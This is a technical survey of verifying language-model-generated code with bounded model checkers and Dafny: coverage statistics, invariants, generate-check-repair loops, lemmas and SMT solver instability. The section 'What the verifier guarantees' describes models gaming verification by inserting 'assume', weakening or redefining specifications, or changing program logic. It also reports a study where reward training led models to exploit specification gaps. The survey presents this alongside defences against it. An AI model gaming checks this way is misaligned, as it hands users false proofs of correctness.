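Another program by Gemma shows how this can happen. It reads a number n and repeatedly subtracts the smallest divisor of n greater than 1 until it reaches zero, counting the steps in a 32-bit integer:

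```cpp
int count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    // find d, the smallest divisor of n
    n -= d;
    count++;
}
```

If n is even, its smallest divisor is 2 and it stays even after the subtraction, so the loop runs n/2 times. For n = 6 billion, that is 3 billion steps, but the counter can hold at most 2,147,483,647. A sanitizer detected the overflow on three of the eight public tests. ESBMC examined ten iterations, found no overflow and reported success.

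Unwinding assertions would have flagged the unfinished loop. Raising the bound wouldn't help in practice, because reaching the overflow would take more than two billion copies of the loop body. In FormAI version 2, a success covers every iteration, since k-induction has to complete the proof. The 16.8% of programs that passed in VulBench-CPP and the 8.27% that passed in FormAI version 2 therefore have different guarantees, although both studies label them as successes.

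Tihanyi and colleagues also do not determine whether the programs that passed are well written or just never read input and so avoid many of the common faults.

### Violations in the checker's own library

A counterexample is also only as reliable as the tool's model of the language and its libraries. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, examined this in an exploratory ESBMC run. They asked four small code models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, to write C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents. They ran ESBMC only on the results that compiled and contained no empty or placeholder functions, about 6% of all model runs. ESBMC checked each function for up to 30 seconds, with a bound of 8 and arbitrary arguments.

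Of the 293 functions checked in the first round, 89 passed, 123 had violations, six timed out and 75 used features that ESBMC could not process. Mahmud and colleagues found that ESBMC located 96 of the 123 violations in its own models of the C++ library, mainly those for text strings and for maps, which store values under keys. These reports typically concerned an invalid or misaligned pointer in library code that no language model had written.

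Some of the violations reported in the library models could still be caused by the generated code, because a function can misuse the library. Mahmud and colleagues didn't inspect these reports individually and don't count them as defects in the generated code. Without them, the share of functions with a violation falls from 42% to 9%. Most reports were still in the library models after the language models used compiler errors to repair their code in two further rounds. ESBMC then checked 601 functions and reported violations in 224, with 179 of those in the library models.

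Gaps in ESBMC's library models also explain many of the functions it could not process. In a sample of 60, the first error in 40 cases came from `insert`, `find` or `substr`, which are ordinary string operations, because the models lacked a version that matched the call. Code that uses the standard library in a normal way may therefore be harder to check than code that avoids it.

VulBench-CPP used the same version of ESBMC, also on C++, but Mahmud and colleagues don't report how many of the violations are in library models. The overflows mostly come from the programs' own arithmetic. The roughly 650 programs with array or null-pointer violations could include more violations in library models.

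FormAI's C programs depend less on such complex libraries, but they also exposed errors in the checker. Tihanyi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a failed check makes a violation "100% certain". They found seven bugs in ESBMC while building version 1 and reported 17 for version 2, including flaws in its implementation of k-induction. ESBMC's developers had fixed 13 of the 17 by publication. Lucas Cordeiro, a co-author of both FormAI papers, is ESBMC's lead developer, as Dantas and colleagues disclose in their survey of the tool. His involvement helps with repairs, but it also means that FormAI isn't an independent test of ESBMC.

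### How undecided programs change the result

Suppose a checker examines N programs, finds violations in v, passes s and leaves u = N − v − s undecided. The true violation rate is v/N if none of the undecided programs contains a violation, and (v + u)/N, or 1 − s/N, if all of them do. The gap between these two rates is u/N, the share of undecided programs.

Reports often drop the undecided programs and give v/(v + s). This ratio equals the violation rate for the whole collection only if violations are as common among undecided programs as among decided ones. The table shows all three figures.

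| Programs | Coverage | Violations if no undecided program has one | Violations among decided programs | Violations if every undecided program has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI version 2, all | 70.3% | 62.1% | 88.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.4% | 57.1% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.4% | 65.1% | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.6% | 67.0% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| VulBench-CPP, all | 39.9% | 23.1% | 57.8% | 83.2% |
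| Generated | 35.5% | 20.2% | 56.9% | 84.7% |
| Human | 58.9% | 35.4% | 60.1% | 76.5% |

For VulBench-CPP, the violation rate could be anywhere from 23.1% to 83.2% if every verdict is correct. The sanitizers found faults in 99 of the programs that passed, which raises the upper end to 84.3%. The lower end would fall if violations on excluded inputs didn't count. The sanitizers reported faults in 657 programs, or 7.4% of the collection, which is a firmer minimum for programs that fail on permitted inputs.

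The ranking of models also depends on whether the violation rate is calculated over all programs or only those on which the checker reached a verdict. In FormAI version 2, GPT-4o-mini has a lower rate than GPT-3.5-turbo over all programs (57.1% against 65.1%) but a higher rate over decided programs (93.1% against 89.9%). Counting only decided programs moves GPT-4o-mini from third best of the nine models to worst, and Gemma-7B from worst to third best.

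Neither ranking is safe, because the answer depends on the undecided programs. Suppose that the same share q of each model's undecided programs contains a violation. The total rates, in per cent, are then

GPT-4o-mini: 57.14 + 38.63q

GPT-3.5-turbo: 65.07 + 27.64q.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo have equal rates when q is about 0.72. GPT-4o-mini's rate is lower below that value and higher above it. The same calculation for VulBench-CPP gives a threshold of about 0.65, above which generated code has a higher violation rate than human code. The value of q probably also differs between models, which makes the comparison even less certain.

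It is hard to guess whether undecided programs are more or less likely to contain violations. A checker can quickly find a bug in the first iteration of a loop, whereas a proof has to cover every iteration, so correct programs are more likely to time out. But long programs with complicated loops and pointers also time out more often, and they have more places for a bug. Tihanyi and colleagues expect that more computing time would reveal further violations among their timeouts, so they describe 62.07% as a minimum.

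VulBench-CPP lets us partly compare decided and undecided programs, because the sanitizers also examined programs that ESBMC couldn't decide. Among the 4,962 programs that ran a test, the sanitizers found faults in 438 of the 2,800 undecided ones (15.6%) and 219 of the 2,162 decided ones (10.1%). Part of the difference may come from the mix of programs, since generated code failed more often at run time and ESBMC decided it less often. Either way, the decided programs aren't a representative sample.

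Selection can distort a comparison even earlier, when researchers choose which programs to check. *Décalage* tested whether asking for secure code reduced violations. In the first round, ESBMC found violations in the generated code of 10 of 138 functions (7.2%) with the security instruction and 17 of 155 (11.0%) without it. But each prompt left a different set of usable functions to check, and the study does not attribute the difference to the instruction.

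The same selection can also affect training data. *VulnScout-C* (2026) describes a small model trained on generated examples to detect vulnerable C code. Its developers started with 52,714 programs and kept the 33,565 (63.7%) for which ESBMC and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave consistent verdicts. ESBMC ran with a time limit of 30 seconds per program and a bound of 8. This filter removes some wrong labels, but it probably also removes many of the programs that are hardest to analyse. Accuracy measured on the remaining programs may overstate how well the detector works on ordinary code.

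### Evidence on newer models

No comparable study of the frontier models of 2026 seems to have appeared. The closest is *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), which gave 500 security-sensitive tasks each to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and left stronger models such as Claude Opus to future work. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and used the company's own analysis tool, which reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 outputs. Rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

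This tool searches for suspicious patterns, such as a request for `n * sizeof(int)` bytes of memory with no check on n, rather than translating whole programs into formulas. It then uses the solver Z3 to check whether some 32-bit value of n makes the multiplication overflow. Z3 found such values for 1,055 of the reported vulnerabilities. But the query covers only the expression, so it ignores any limit on n elsewhere in the program. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers use 64 bits for memory sizes, and the same multiplication wouldn't overflow on them for a positive 32-bit n.

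Blain and Noiseux picked seven findings to test in practice, and six led to a working fault or attack. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how many of the other findings are real. The tool has no category for undecided programs and counts a program as clean if no pattern matches. The 44.2% of programs counted as clean have therefore passed a much weaker check than a bounded model checker performs.

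Better models may well make fewer of the simple mistakes that dominate FormAI, such as reading text without a length limit. But missing library functions and long loops would still hinder the checker in any program that uses them. Longer programs could even lower coverage. In FormAI version 2, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest programs (104 lines on average) and had the highest timeout rate (37%), while Gemma-7B wrote the shortest (67 lines) and had the lowest rate (16%).

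Researchers have tested stronger models with deductive verifiers. *VeriContest* (2026), for instance, gives competition tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and checks their solutions with Verus, a verifier for Rust. The models must write the specification and proof annotations as well as the code.

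## How do language models and deductive verifiers work together?

Experts used to write the loop invariants and other hints that a deductive verifier needs. Language models can now write many of them, and the verifier checks each one.

### The three conditions for a loop

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give an example close to this method, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

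```dafny
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2*s == n*(n+1)
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2*s == i*(i+1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The postcondition states the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 with both sides multiplied by two to avoid division. Overflow can't occur because Dafny's `int` type has no size limit.

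Dafny translates the method into an intermediate language called Boogie, derives verification conditions and sends them to the solver Z3, as *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes. A loop produces three conditions, which Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, state as a general rule. The invariant must hold when the loop starts, every iteration must preserve it, and when the loop test fails, the invariant must imply the postcondition. For `Sum` the conditions are:

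- Entry: n ≥ 0 → (0 ≤ 0 ≤ n ∧ 2·0 = 0·1)
- Preservation: (0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ 2s = i(i + 1) ∧ i < n) → (0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n ∧ 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2))
- Exit: (0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ 2s = i(i + 1) ∧ i ≥ n) → 2s = n(n + 1)

The entry condition is true because i and s both start at 0. For preservation, the body raises i by 1 and adds the new value of i to s. Since 2s = i(i + 1), the new total satisfies 2(s + i + 1) = i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2). On exit, i ≤ n and i ≥ n together give i = n, which turns the invariant into the postcondition. Dafny also checks that the loop ends, which is true because n − i falls by 1 in each iteration and never drops below 0.

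Without the two `invariant` lines, the exit condition fails. The verifier then knows nothing about i and s after the loop except that i ≥ n, so the condition becomes

(n ≥ 0 ∧ i ≥ n) → 2s = n(n + 1).

This is false for n = 1, i = 1 and s = 0. The program never ends with those values, but nothing in the formula excludes them. The exit condition also fails if only one of the two lines is missing. Without the bounds on i, the values n = 1, i = 2 and s = 3 satisfy the equation but not the postcondition, and without the equation, s could have any value.

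A mistake in an invariant or in the code can break the other two conditions. If the bounds were 0 ≤ i < n, the entry condition would fail when n = 0 and the preservation condition would fail when i = n − 1. If the body added i to s before increasing i, preservation would fail because the doubled total would be 2 too small.

### Who writes what

Researchers have combined models and verifiers in four main ways, which differ in how much the model writes.

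| Given to the model | Written by the model |
|---|---|
| Code and specification | Invariants and assertions |
| Specification | Code and proof |
| Request in plain language | Specification, code and proof |
| Request for a program in an ordinary language | Specification, code and proof in Dafny, which a compiler then translates |

When the code and specification already exist, the model only has to add the annotations the verifier needs to prove that the code meets the specification. The Dafny project's website gives the example of a method that finds the integer square root r of N by raising r while (r + 1)² ≤ N. Its postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The right half holds because the loop ends only when its test is false, but Dafny needs the invariant r² ≤ N to prove the left half. The project's tool, dafny-annotator, prompts a model for five candidate annotations and tries each one in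 every possible position. It keeps the first that Dafny can prove and repeats this for up to five rounds.

An invariant that Dafny can prove may still be useless for proving the target property. Wei and colleagues give a C program with a variable x that must never equal 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is divisible by 7. Their tool, Quokka, therefore checks in parallel whether each candidate invariant is always true and whether the target property follows from it.

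A model might also change the program to make it easier to prove. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) prevents this with a tool that compares the model's output with the original and rejects changes to the program's logic. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) have the model write the contracts too, using the code, its comments and its tests.

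In AxDafny, the model receives a specification and writes both the code and its proof. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications for this purpose. The model can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct, but the resulting program may be slow.

If the model also writes the specification, users don't need to know a formal language, but somebody still has to check that the specification matches the request. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to turn published algorithms into verified programs. The model first writes pseudocode and a contract. A person reviews both, and a tool then locks the contract while the model works on the proof. The collection contains 37 algorithms and more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. It includes the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity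 test, which checks how well connected a graph is, and for which Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof. They finished many of the proofs within hours or a few days. However, the models had probably seen these well-known algorithms in training, and the study did not include a controlled comparison with human experts.

Dafny can also be hidden from the user. In a prototype by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turns a request into a Dafny specification and describes that specification to the user in plain language. Once the user agrees, the model writes the code and its proof, and Dafny compiles the code to Python.

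Li and colleagues tried this with a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but mistyped n − 3 as n − 4 in the rule. This left the rule undefined for n = 3, where it referred to a term with a negative index. The model added a starting value for n = 3, and the new definition passed Dafny's checks even though it wasn't what the user wanted. The plain-language summary mentioned the extra value, which gave the user a chance to correct the typo.

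On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, the prototype produced verified code for 144, and 127 of these programs (77% of all tasks) passed all the tests. The same model passed 86% when it wrote Python directly. Using direct Python whenever the prototype failed would have raised the rate to about 88%. Of the 17 verified programs that failed, some had the wrong algorithm, and others failed because the prompt was ambiguous or because Dafny's data types didn't match Python's. Emergence AI's *VCG*, a newer Dafny-to-Python system, passes 94.4% by the company's own count, but it uses a different model, so the improvement may not come from its design.

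*Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) lists C#, Java, JavaScript and Go, along with Python, as languages Dafny can be compiled to. A newer compiler translates Dafny into Rust, and *Performant Readable and Interoperable Rust from Dafny* reports that its output was at most 22% slower than native Rust in nine of ten benchmarks. AWS produces its encryption toolkit for Rust from Dafny code.

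### Generate, check and repair

Most of these systems use some form of the same loop. This version follows AxDafny:

```
input: task, specification, attempt limit N
feedback := none
notes := empty

repeat up to N times:
    program := model(task, specification, feedback, notes)
    if program changes the specification
       or contains a forbidden shortcut:
        feedback := the offending lines
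    else:
        result := verifier(program, time limit)
        if result is "verified":
            if a reviewing model finds no cheating:
                return program
            feedback := the reviewer's objection
        else:
            feedback := the verifier's messages
    notes := summary of lessons from all attempts so far

return "undecided"
```

The model receives its latest attempt in full, along with the notes on earlier ones. Breen and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts per task. AxDafny produced accepted programs for 56.4% of the competition problems, while GPT-5.5 did so for 11.6% in a single attempt. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

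In a fairer test, Faria and colleagues removed the annotations from 110 Dafny programs and gave Claude Opus 4.5 five attempts to restore them. It succeeded on 51.8% of the programs when the attempts were independent and on 90.0% when it saw the verifier's messages after each failure. For GPT-4, a much older model, the messages raised the success rate only from 29.1% to 30.9%. The benefit of the feedback therefore depends on whether the model can use it.

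Different messages support different repairs:

| Verifier message | What the model can infer | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax or type error | Dafny can't interpret the program at a known place | Rewrite the faulty line |
| Invariant not proved on entry | The starting values may violate it | Correct the invariant or the starting values |
| Invariant not preserved | One iteration may break it | Correct the code or invariant, or add another invariant |
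| Postcondition not proved | The result may be wrong, or the known facts may be too weak | Correct the code or strengthen an invariant |
| Precondition of a call not proved | The known facts may not justify the call | Add a check, or prove the missing fact |
| Assertion not proved | The claim may be false or need an intermediate step | Correct it or add a proof |
| Termination not proved | Dafny can't show that the loop or recursion ends | Supply a quantity that shrinks each time |
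| Timeout | Some check took too long | Check the conditions separately or split the proof |

If the model omits the bounds on i in `Sum`, Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition. The model can then look for a missing fact about the end of the loop. Dafny can sometimes also give concrete values that violate a condition, but the program may never reach them, as with i = 2 and n = 1 in the example.

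A timeout is the verifier's least informative message. Dafny usually puts several conditions into one query, so a timeout may not identify which condition caused the problem. Wesselink and colleagues list four possible causes of a failed or timed-out check: a false statement, an invariant that is too weak, a fact missing from the proof, or too much material for the solver to search through. Each needs a different repair. For example, splitting the query or allowing more time won't make a false statement provable.

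Timeouts can also take up most of the verification time. Faria and colleagues set a one-minute limit, and their checks took 9.7 seconds on average, or 1.9 seconds excluding timeouts. If each timeout used the full minute, about 13% of the checks timed out and accounted for more than 80% of the total time.

One response is to send each condition to the solver separately. When Wesselink and colleagues did this for one version of the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of mutually connected points in a graph, the solver's work fell by 95%. But separate queries can repeat work, and the main method of another algorithm ran out of memory until the researchers hid some of the surrounding facts from the solver.

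Wesselink and colleagues also look for false or weak invariants before attempting a proof. They run a Python version of the program on random inputs and test whether each proposed invariant holds. Then they change the values of variables, keep only the changed states that still satisfy the invariant, and run one more iteration. In `Sum`, the statement s ≥ i is true throughout every real run, but starting from i = −3 and s = −3, one iteration gives i = −2 and s = −5, which breaks it. This shows that the model must add another fact, in this case i ≥ 0. These tests can't prove that an invariant is correct, but they can stop the model from spending hours on an impossible proof. Wesselink and colleagues ran them on seven failures that remained after every attempt to speed up the solver, and all seven statements were false.

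Repeated repairs tend to leave unnecessary hints in the program. In Faria and colleagues' best-performing setup, which combined Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2, the annotated programs were 63.2% longer than the human-written versions. A tool then removed lines one at a time, restoring any line whose removal made verification fail or take longer. This reduced the excess to 10.6%.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

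A *lemma* is a statement that the verifier proves once and can then use elsewhere. In Dafny it looks like a method with a contract, but it has no effect when the program runs. Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025), in *Dissect-and-Restore*, show why even a simple loop may need one. Their specification defines the sum of a list as the first element plus the sum of the rest, so for three elements it is a + (b + (c + 0)). The loop adds elements from left to right and computes ((0 + a) + b) + c. The two results are obviously equal to a person, but Dafny doesn't find the argument by itself. It needs this lemma:

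```dafny
lemma SumExtend(a: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures seqSum(a) ==
          seqSum(a[..|a|-1]) + a[|a|-1]
```

The lemma states that the sum of a list equals the sum of everything before the last element, plus the last element. The proof is by induction, in which the lemma calls itself on a shorter list. With this fact, Dafny can show that each iteration preserves the running total.

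Separate lemmas also reduce how much the solver has to process at once. Wesselink and colleagues found that proving an elementary fact about sets or arithmetic inside a large method could take as much computation as proving a difficult one, but proving it in its own lemma took almost none.

Wang and colleagues' system, Prometheus, breaks both the code and its proof into smaller parts. A language model first rewrites a method with nested loops as several methods with at most one loop each, and writes contracts for the new methods. Prometheus then works on each method in turn. If Dafny can't prove an assertion or invariant, a model judges whether the statement is likely to be true. If so, the model states a lemma that would imply it, and Prometheus checks that the method verifies with the lemma's help before trying to prove the lemma, which may require further lemmas.

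The model makes up to ten attempts at each lemma, then another ten with less random output. If these fail, Prometheus goes back to the statement that required the lemma and looks for a different proof. After a timeout, it has the model write a new version instead of trying to repair a particular line. Once everything verifies, the model merges the pieces back into the original structure and Dafny checks the result.

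The baseline used the same main model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in a plain repair loop that used Dafny's messages. Both systems had five tries at each task.

| Tasks | Plain repair loop | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple programs | 89 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Harder programs | 15 of 22 (68%) | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| Specifications rewritten to fit the code less closely | 4 of 13 (30%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Complex programs, with a human proof outline | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7 of 8 (87%) |

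The four additional harder programs that Prometheus solved all had nested loops. Each system solved nine of the 12 programs without nested loops. The 87% success rate on complex programs overstates reliability, because a program counted as solved if any of five tries succeeded. Over all 40 runs, Prometheus succeeded in 18 and the baseline in six.

The samples are small, and part of the gain may come from a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which Prometheus used to judge whether statements were provable. Splitting further didn't always help. On eight tasks with nested loops, Prometheus solved seven when the inner loop received the whole list, but only five when it received just the part it needed. In those cases, the model often struggled to relate facts about the part to the whole list.

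Claude Sonnet 3.7 is long out of date. Newer models may need less help with nested loops, but they still use many lemmas on hard problems. The 37 algorithms that Wesselink and colleagues verified with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 contain 2,371 lemmas, an average of 64 per algorithm.

*Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) presents ProofSaX, a tool that splits proofs without using a language model. It searches systematically for missing hints in proofs about distributed systems, in which several computers must coordinate. One example is a library where each person may have at most one book. Every step either lends out a book or takes one back, so ProofSaX tries to prove the rule separately for lending and returning. For each case that fails, it tries a few common kinds of hint, such as calling an existing lemma or revealing a definition that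 the programmer had hidden from the solver. Ten machines check up to 200 candidates at once.

To test ProofSaX, Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos removed hints from finished proofs. With one hint missing, it completed 86 of 103 proofs, taking between one minute and two hours. With several missing, it completed 32 of 42, all chosen from cases where it could already replace a single missing hint. With every hint removed, it completed eight of 49. The baseline, Dafny without the missing hints, fails on all of these tasks by design, so the study doesn't show whether ProofSaX would do better than a language model or another search tool.

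ProofSaX can call lemmas, but it can't create them or generate the conditions needed to divide a proof into new cases. On one lemma it checked 235,000 candidates over two hours without success, because the proof needed such a condition. In seven of the ten failures with several missing hints, the proof needed two lemma calls, which ProofSaX doesn't try because there would be too many combinations. A language model could propose the lemmas and cases, and a systematic search could then fill in the small steps. Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos suggest adding language models as future work.

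### What the verifier guarantees

If the verifier is correct, the user doesn't have to trust the model's invariants. Wei and colleagues prove this for Quokka. If the verifier shows that a proposed invariant q is always true, and that the target property p holds whenever q does, then p holds in every execution, because assuming q excludes none of them. If the verifier finds a counterexample to p while assuming q, that counterexample is also valid, because the assumption can only remove executions. If the verifier can't establish q and finds no counterexample to p, the result is inconclusive.

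The same reasoning applies to assertions and lemmas, provided that the verifier really proves them. Dafny also has commands that skip a proof. A model could add this line at the end of `Sum`:

```dafny
assume 2*s == n*(n+1);
```

A model can use `assume` to make Dafny accept a postcondition even if the loop is wrong. AxDafny rejects programs that contain `assume` or similar shortcuts. Faria and colleagues also tell their models not to switch off the termination check, since a program that loops forever could then pass verification.

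A model can also weaken the specification. Checking that the contract's text is unchanged isn't enough, because a contract may refer to definitions elsewhere. If a contract requires a list to be `Sorted`, a model could leave that line alone and redefine `Sorted` to be true for every list. Wesselink and colleagues prevent this by locking every definition the contract depends on. AxDafny uses a second language model to look for such changes. This is weaker protection because that model can make mistakes.

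Even an untouched specification may be too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) rewarded models during training when Dafny accepted their programs. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

Tests can expose some of these gaps, because Dafny checks each call against the contract alone. The following test passes because the contract of `Sum` implies that 2r = 12:

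```dafny
var r := Sum(3);
assert r == 6;
```

If the postcondition were only "s is not negative", the assertion would fail even though the code computes 6. Faria and colleagues include such tests with each program. They found that in seven of 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, Dafny verified the method itself but the tests revealed a missing or weak postcondition. Tests can miss the same kinds of error as the person who writes them, so they don't guarantee that the contract is complete.

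A Dafny proof applies to the Dafny program. If a compiler translates the program into Python or Rust, the user must also trust the compiler and any code that connects the result to other software.

The proof usually doesn't cover speed or memory use. Breen and colleagues compiled 127 verified solutions to easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran the original tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 exceeded the time limit and six ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer. Dafny's slow Python versions of sets and maps caused some of the delay. The specifications also didn't limit running time, so a slow algorithm could satisfy them.

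## Why do correct proofs time out?

A deductive verifier can time out on a program even when the code, specification and invariants are all correct. The usual cause is how SMT solvers handle "for all" statements, which verifiers need to describe lists, function definitions and many loop invariants.

### Choosing instances

Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, give the example of a loop that finds an upper bound for the numbers in a list a. Before step i, the variable ub must be at least as large as every earlier element:

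for all j: 0 ≤ j < i → a[j] ≤ ub.

The loop body raises ub to a[i] if a[i] is larger. Call the new value ub′. To prove that the invariant still holds, the solver assumes the opposite, that some index k satisfies 0 ≤ k < i + 1 and a[k] > ub′. If k < i, the old invariant gives a[k] ≤ ub ≤ ub′. Otherwise k = i, and the definition of ub′ gives a[i] ≤ ub′. Both cases contradict a[k] > ub′.

The invariant covers infinitely many values of j, but this proof needs only one *instance* of it, the one with j = k. Solvers choose instances using *triggers*, which are patterns attached to "for all" statements. The trigger here is a[j], and the solver creates an instance for each term in the query that matches it. The term a[k] matches with j = k, which gives the instance the proof needs. The term a[i] matches too, but that instance is useless because the invariant doesn't cover j = i.

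A trigger that is too specific can block a proof. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) describes a Verus proof that assumes every element s[i] of a list is even. If the trigger is `is_even(s[i])`, Verus can't prove that s[3] is divisible by 2, because the term `is_even(s[3])` doesn't appear in the query. With the shorter trigger `s[i]`, the proof succeeds.

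### A matching loop

A trigger that is too general can make the solver create instances without end. Take the axiom

for all x: f(x) = f(g(x)), with trigger f(x),

and a query that contains the term f(a).

| Step | Matching term | Value of x | New instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(a) | a | f(a) = f(g(a)) |
| 2 | f(g(a)) | g(a) | f(g(a)) = f(g(g(a))) |
| 3 | f(g(g(a))) | g(g(a)) | f(g(g(a))) = f(g(g(g(a)))) |

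Each instance contains a new term that starts with f and matches the trigger again, which creates a *matching loop*. All the instances are true, but the solver can keep producing them until it reaches its time limit. The loop would end if the solver derived g(a) = a, because step 2 would then repeat step 1.

The trigger f(g(x)) avoids the loop. The term f(a) no longer matches, so nothing happens until the query contains a term such as f(g(g(a))). From that term the solver derives f(g(a)) = f(g(g(a))), then f(a) = f(g(a)), and stops because f(a) doesn't match. *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers* (Leino and Pit-Claudel, 2016) presents ways for Dafny to choose triggers that avoid such loops.

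A solver can't simply refuse to follow every loop, because some lead to a proof. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use the axiom

for all x: f(x + 1) > f(x), with trigger f(x),

together with f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0. The trigger produces f(1) > f(0), f(2) > f(1) and f(3) > f(2), which together contradict f(3) < 0. Without the condition f(3) < 0 there is no contradiction to find, and the same trigger could produce instances for ever.

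Solvers therefore limit the depth of such chains. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and each new term is one level deeper than the term that triggered it. In the example, f(1) has depth 1 and f(2) has depth 2, so the instance f(3) > f(2) needs a limit of at least 3. With a limit of 2, the solver would return "unknown" even though the query has a three-step proof.

### Irrelevant facts and multiplication

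The essential formulas in the upper-bound example take about 30 lines. The query that Verus generates has about 6,000 lines because it includes axioms for lists and other standard constructs. Each "for all" axiom can create terms that trigger others, so even an axiom that has nothing to do with the proof can slow the solver down a lot.

When a solver proves a query, it can report which facts it used. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) compared these facts with the full queries in five projects verified with Dafny or F\*, a similar tool. The typical query contained thousands of facts, and the proof did not use 96% to 99.9% of them.

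Multiplying two unknowns causes a different problem. For example, to prove x·y ≥ x for positive whole numbers, a solver can use the fact x·(y − 1) ≥ 0, but the product x·(y − 1) doesn't appear in the query. Whole-number arithmetic with such products is undecidable, so solvers use heuristics to choose which facts about products to try. If they choose unhelpful facts, they can again run out of time.

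### Why a harmless edit can break a proof

*Solver instability* is a change in a solver's success or running time caused by edits that leave the meaning of the query unchanged. The depth limit is one source of it. Cebeci and colleagues add a second axiom to their example:

for all x: f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x), with trigger f(x).

Each instance creates two new terms that match the trigger, so the number of instances can double with each step. The user can keep these chains short by giving the axiom a weight of 3, which makes each instance add 3 to the depth.

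The solver can now reach f(2) in two ways. One instance of the new axiom gives it depth 3, while two instances of the original axiom give it depth 2. With a limit of 3, the solver can create the final instance, f(3) > f(2), only if f(2) has depth 2. In earlier versions of Z3, the recorded depth could depend on the order in which the solver explored the proof, so the same query could end in a proof or in "unknown".

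Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to use the smallest depth it has found, and version 5.0 includes the change. They tested it on 55 queries, mostly from Dafny projects, with 100 equivalent versions of each. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. The same researchers had proposed in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025) that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a theoretical limit. The new result supports this for "unknown" answers, but the change did not remove the cause of most timeouts.

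### How common instability is

*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name for measuring instability. The tool makes 60 versions of a query by renaming its symbols, 60 by reordering its assertions and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. The solver gets 60 seconds for each version. Allowing for sampling error, a query is stable if at least 95% of the versions succeed, unsolvable if fewer than 5% do, and unstable in between. It is also unstable if the three kinds of change lead to different categories. If the successful versions take 48 seconds or more on average, Mariposa doesn't classify the query as unstable, since the failures may only reflect the time limit.

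They applied Mariposa to 17,043 queries from six projects and found that 2.6% were unstable with Z3 4.12.1, the newest version at the time.

| Project | Verifier | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, a security monitor | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partly rewritten | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV, a key-value store | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, with a different treatment of memory | Dafny | 5,600 | 3.1% |
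| DICE\*, a secure start-up protocol | F\* | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| vWasm, a compiler for isolating untrusted code | F\* | 1,755 | 0.2% |

Even a small share of unstable queries can affect most programs. If 2.6% of queries are unstable and they are spread at random, a program with 100 queries has a 93% chance of containing at least one. The figures come from finished projects, whose developers had usually repaired the worst cases, so instability is probably more common during development.

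vWasm's developers did a lot of manual work to achieve its low share. They switched off Z3's solver for non-linear arithmetic, chose triggers by hand and used few "for all" statements. Developers of other systems have also reported unstable proofs about multiplication, but Mariposa doesn't measure the effect of multiplication separately. Serval restricts users to a decidable logic, which may explain why the rewritten Komodo is more stable. The rewrite lacks some of the Dafny version's features, but leaving out the queries for those features lowers the Dafny version's share only to 4.3%.

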